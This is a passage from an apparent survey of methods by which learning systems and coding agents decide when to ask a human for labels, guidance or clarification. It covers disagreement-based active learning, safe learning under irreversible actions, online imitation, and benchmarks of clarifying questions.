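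*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) analyses learners that face inputs in any order. Its bound on the number of questions uses the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence in which each input is still open after all the earlier ones are answered. For a finite class, this dimension is at most one less than the number of hypotheses, which gives the limit of seven for the file rules. Thresholds have no limit, as we saw when points arrived each closer to the cut-off than the last. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the bound instead uses a version of the disagreement coefficient that is never larger than the eluder dimension.

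Taylor and colleagues want a system that makes no significant mistakes after some initial period. They reject methods that are right 95% of the time, since one error may be disastrous. The closest existing framework they discuss is KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning. In the version MIRI's talk describes, the learner either states the probability that a person would label a picture as, for example, a cat, or declines to answer and sees one person's label. It fails if a stated probability is off by more than ε. With high probability, it can avoid failing while declining only a limited number of times, whatever the order of the inputs, but efficient methods exist only for simple classes such as small finite sets and linear functions with few features. Without the assumption that some hypothesis is correct, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of features.

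The guarantee against silent errors is also much weaker in the agnostic case, where inferred labels only match the predictions of the best hypothesis, h*. That hypothesis is best only for the distribution the system learned from, so it may do badly on unfamiliar inputs.

### Operators who are wrong, unsure or busy

If each reply has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in three replies is 14%. If the operator wrongly says "delete" about the marked file, the system will conclude that marks don't matter and delete every old file, while a wrong "keep" about the second file only makes it too cautious. The system could ask about three files of each type and go with the majority, which takes nine questions and lowers the chance of a wrong rule to about 2%. But this doesn't help if the operator has misunderstood the policy and makes the same mistake each time.

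An operator may also decline to answer. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies labellers who decline more often, and make more mistakes, near the boundary between the classes. The learner can use the refusals to find the boundary. If the labeller answers with probability of order Δ^α at distance Δ from the boundary, the learner needs about ε^(−α) questions to locate it to within ε, up to logarithmic factors. Intuitively, the labeller answers only about one question in ε^(−α) at distance ε, so it takes about that many questions to measure how often they answer. For ε = 1%, this is of order 100 questions when α is 1 and 10 when α is 1/2. If the operators have no settled view, the case is irreducibly ambiguous and more questions don't help.

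CAL asks even if only one implausible hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which makes sense only if an error is far worse than an interruption. If a wrong deletion is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary question, the system should ask only when the chance of error is above 0.1%. To apply this threshold, it needs a probability for each hypothesis, which a version space doesn't provide.

If no operator is available, the system also needs something safe to do while it waits. If the question is whether to delete a file, it can keep the file, since someone can still delete it the next day. A self-driving car in traffic may have no equally safe option.

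### When a mistake can't be undone

In the file example, the system's decisions don't affect which files arrive next, but in other settings a system's decisions often do affect its later inputs. Taylor and colleagues imagine that the Soviets learn about the tank classifier and start disguising their tanks as American ones. The classifier's inputs would then no longer come from the distribution it was trained on.

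Some actions also have permanent effects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it tries the wrong one, it can't use what it learns. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error.

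Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent asks when a situation is unlike those it knows, and otherwise relies on what it has learned from similar ones. This requires a measure of distance between situations and mentor advice that carries over to nearby ones.

Over T steps, the agent's total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and its number of questions both provably grow more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per step and the rate of asking fall towards zero. The comparison uses the situations the mentor would have reached, not the ones the agent reached. If the agent wrecks its car, the lost reward therefore counts against it even if it acts as well as possible afterwards.

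Progress can be extremely slow, though. When situations have n dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about four million times as many in ten. The result also depends on how distance between situations is measured. If the measure ignores legal holds, the agent can't tell a held file from the files around it.

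### Imitating an operator

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) use disagreement to decide when an imitator should act by itself. The imitator keeps a set of models of its demonstrator, each with a probability based on how well it has predicted the demonstrator's past actions. At each step, the imitator considers the most probable models and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. When these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

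Suppose one model predicts that the demonstrator would delete a file with probability 90% and keep it with probability 10%, while another predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator deletes the file with probability 60%, keeps it with probability 10%, and asks with probability 30%. When it asks, the demonstrator decides. If all the models agree, it never asks.

As long as the true model is among those it considers, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. If it asks with probability θ_q, an action that the demonstrator would take with probability q has a total probability of at most (1 + θ_q)·q, so an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero. These factors multiply over many steps. If the imitator asks with probability at most 1% at each of 100 steps, any sequence of events is at most 2.7 times as likely as it would be under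 the demonstrator. These bounds hold even if the demonstrator's behaviour is random and the environment never restarts.

Cohen and colleagues tested this in a simulated travel agency, where an employee chooses restaurants for three clients who quit if the choices don't match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models. Over 32,768 steps it asked an average of about 487 times, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. Only about 12,300 of those steps involved a restaurant, so it asked about roughly 4% of the restaurant choices.

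The proven bound on asking is far too loose to explain this. It applies to the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and for this example it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start out equally likely. Cohen and colleagues say that one of the main weaknesses of their results is that the set of models must include a true one.

Sekhari and colleagues consider an expert who sometimes suggests the wrong action. They show that learning only from recordings of such an expert can take on the order of 2ᴴ recordings for a task with H steps, or about a billion for 30 steps. This exponential growth disappears if the learner can ask about the situations it reaches. Their method, RAVIOLI, decides when to ask with a regression-based test similar to COAL's.

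The bounds on mistakes and questions require the expert to be confident only in situations that the best version of the expert's own policy would reach. This is reasonable for driving, since a human driver may be unsure what to do in an emergency they would normally have avoided.

The method can also combine several experts, such as one good at highway driving and another good at city driving. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, each expert was competent only for some positions of the cart and acted at random elsewhere. The learner combined their advice and solved the task, which none of them could do alone. With a single expert, it made far fewer requests than DAgger, a standard method that asks at every step, but took longer to learn. These experiments used an approximation of the method with a tiny neural network. Sekhari and colleagues note that the exact method is impractical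 to compute for anything much more complex than linear functions.

### Coding agents that ask

Recent work on language models uses a similar test without an explicit hypothesis class. A request for a program often leaves details open, such as what to do with an empty list. ClarifyGPT writes several programs for the same request and runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, it asks the user to clarify the request.

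But programs can also differ because one of them has a bug. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from possible questions. For each question, it writes two plausible answers and generates three programs for each answer. It counts an output as reliable if at least two of an answer's three programs agree on it, and keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different reliable outputs on some input. Before this step, it drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.

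The study tested four coding agents on 419 incomplete requests and 80 complete ones, allowing at most five questions per task. The benchmark lists the necessary questions. In the table, precision is the share of the agent's questions that matched a listed question it had not already asked, and recall is the share of the listed questions that it asked. F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
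|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to decide | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume (a second agent reviews the decision) | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

When disagreement between programs was the only trigger for asking, about one question in six was necessary. CONTRA did much better but still missed 62% of the necessary questions. Comparing the programs' behaviour accounts for only part of its advantage. With GPT-5-mini, removing that comparison lowered precision from 36% to 28%, while removing the check for questions the request already answers lowered it to 26%.

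The number of questions alone is a poor measure of such systems. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asks questions about 85.6% of vague instructions and judges correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague or clear. Other methods in the same comparison asked at similar rates but differed substantially in how well they judged when to ask.

The legal hold problem also appears in practice. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that language models often settle on one wrong reading of an unclear request. One task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs all returned the largest number, but the intended answer was the largest whole number. Because the programs agreed, a method that looks for disagreement would not have asked for clarification.

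In simulated conversations, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a wrong program without asking a question in 11% to 49.7% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Asking still raised the share of correct programs on a set of ambiguous programming tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with about 76% when the original descriptions were clear. When the description contradicted itself, asking raised the share only from 11.2% to 13.8%.

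Generating more programs reveals more readings but is expensive. The agent needs about 300 programs per task for 95% confidence that any readings it has not yet found have a combined probability below 1%. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost $391 for 378 short tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one program per task. Even then, the right reading may be one that the model almost never produces.
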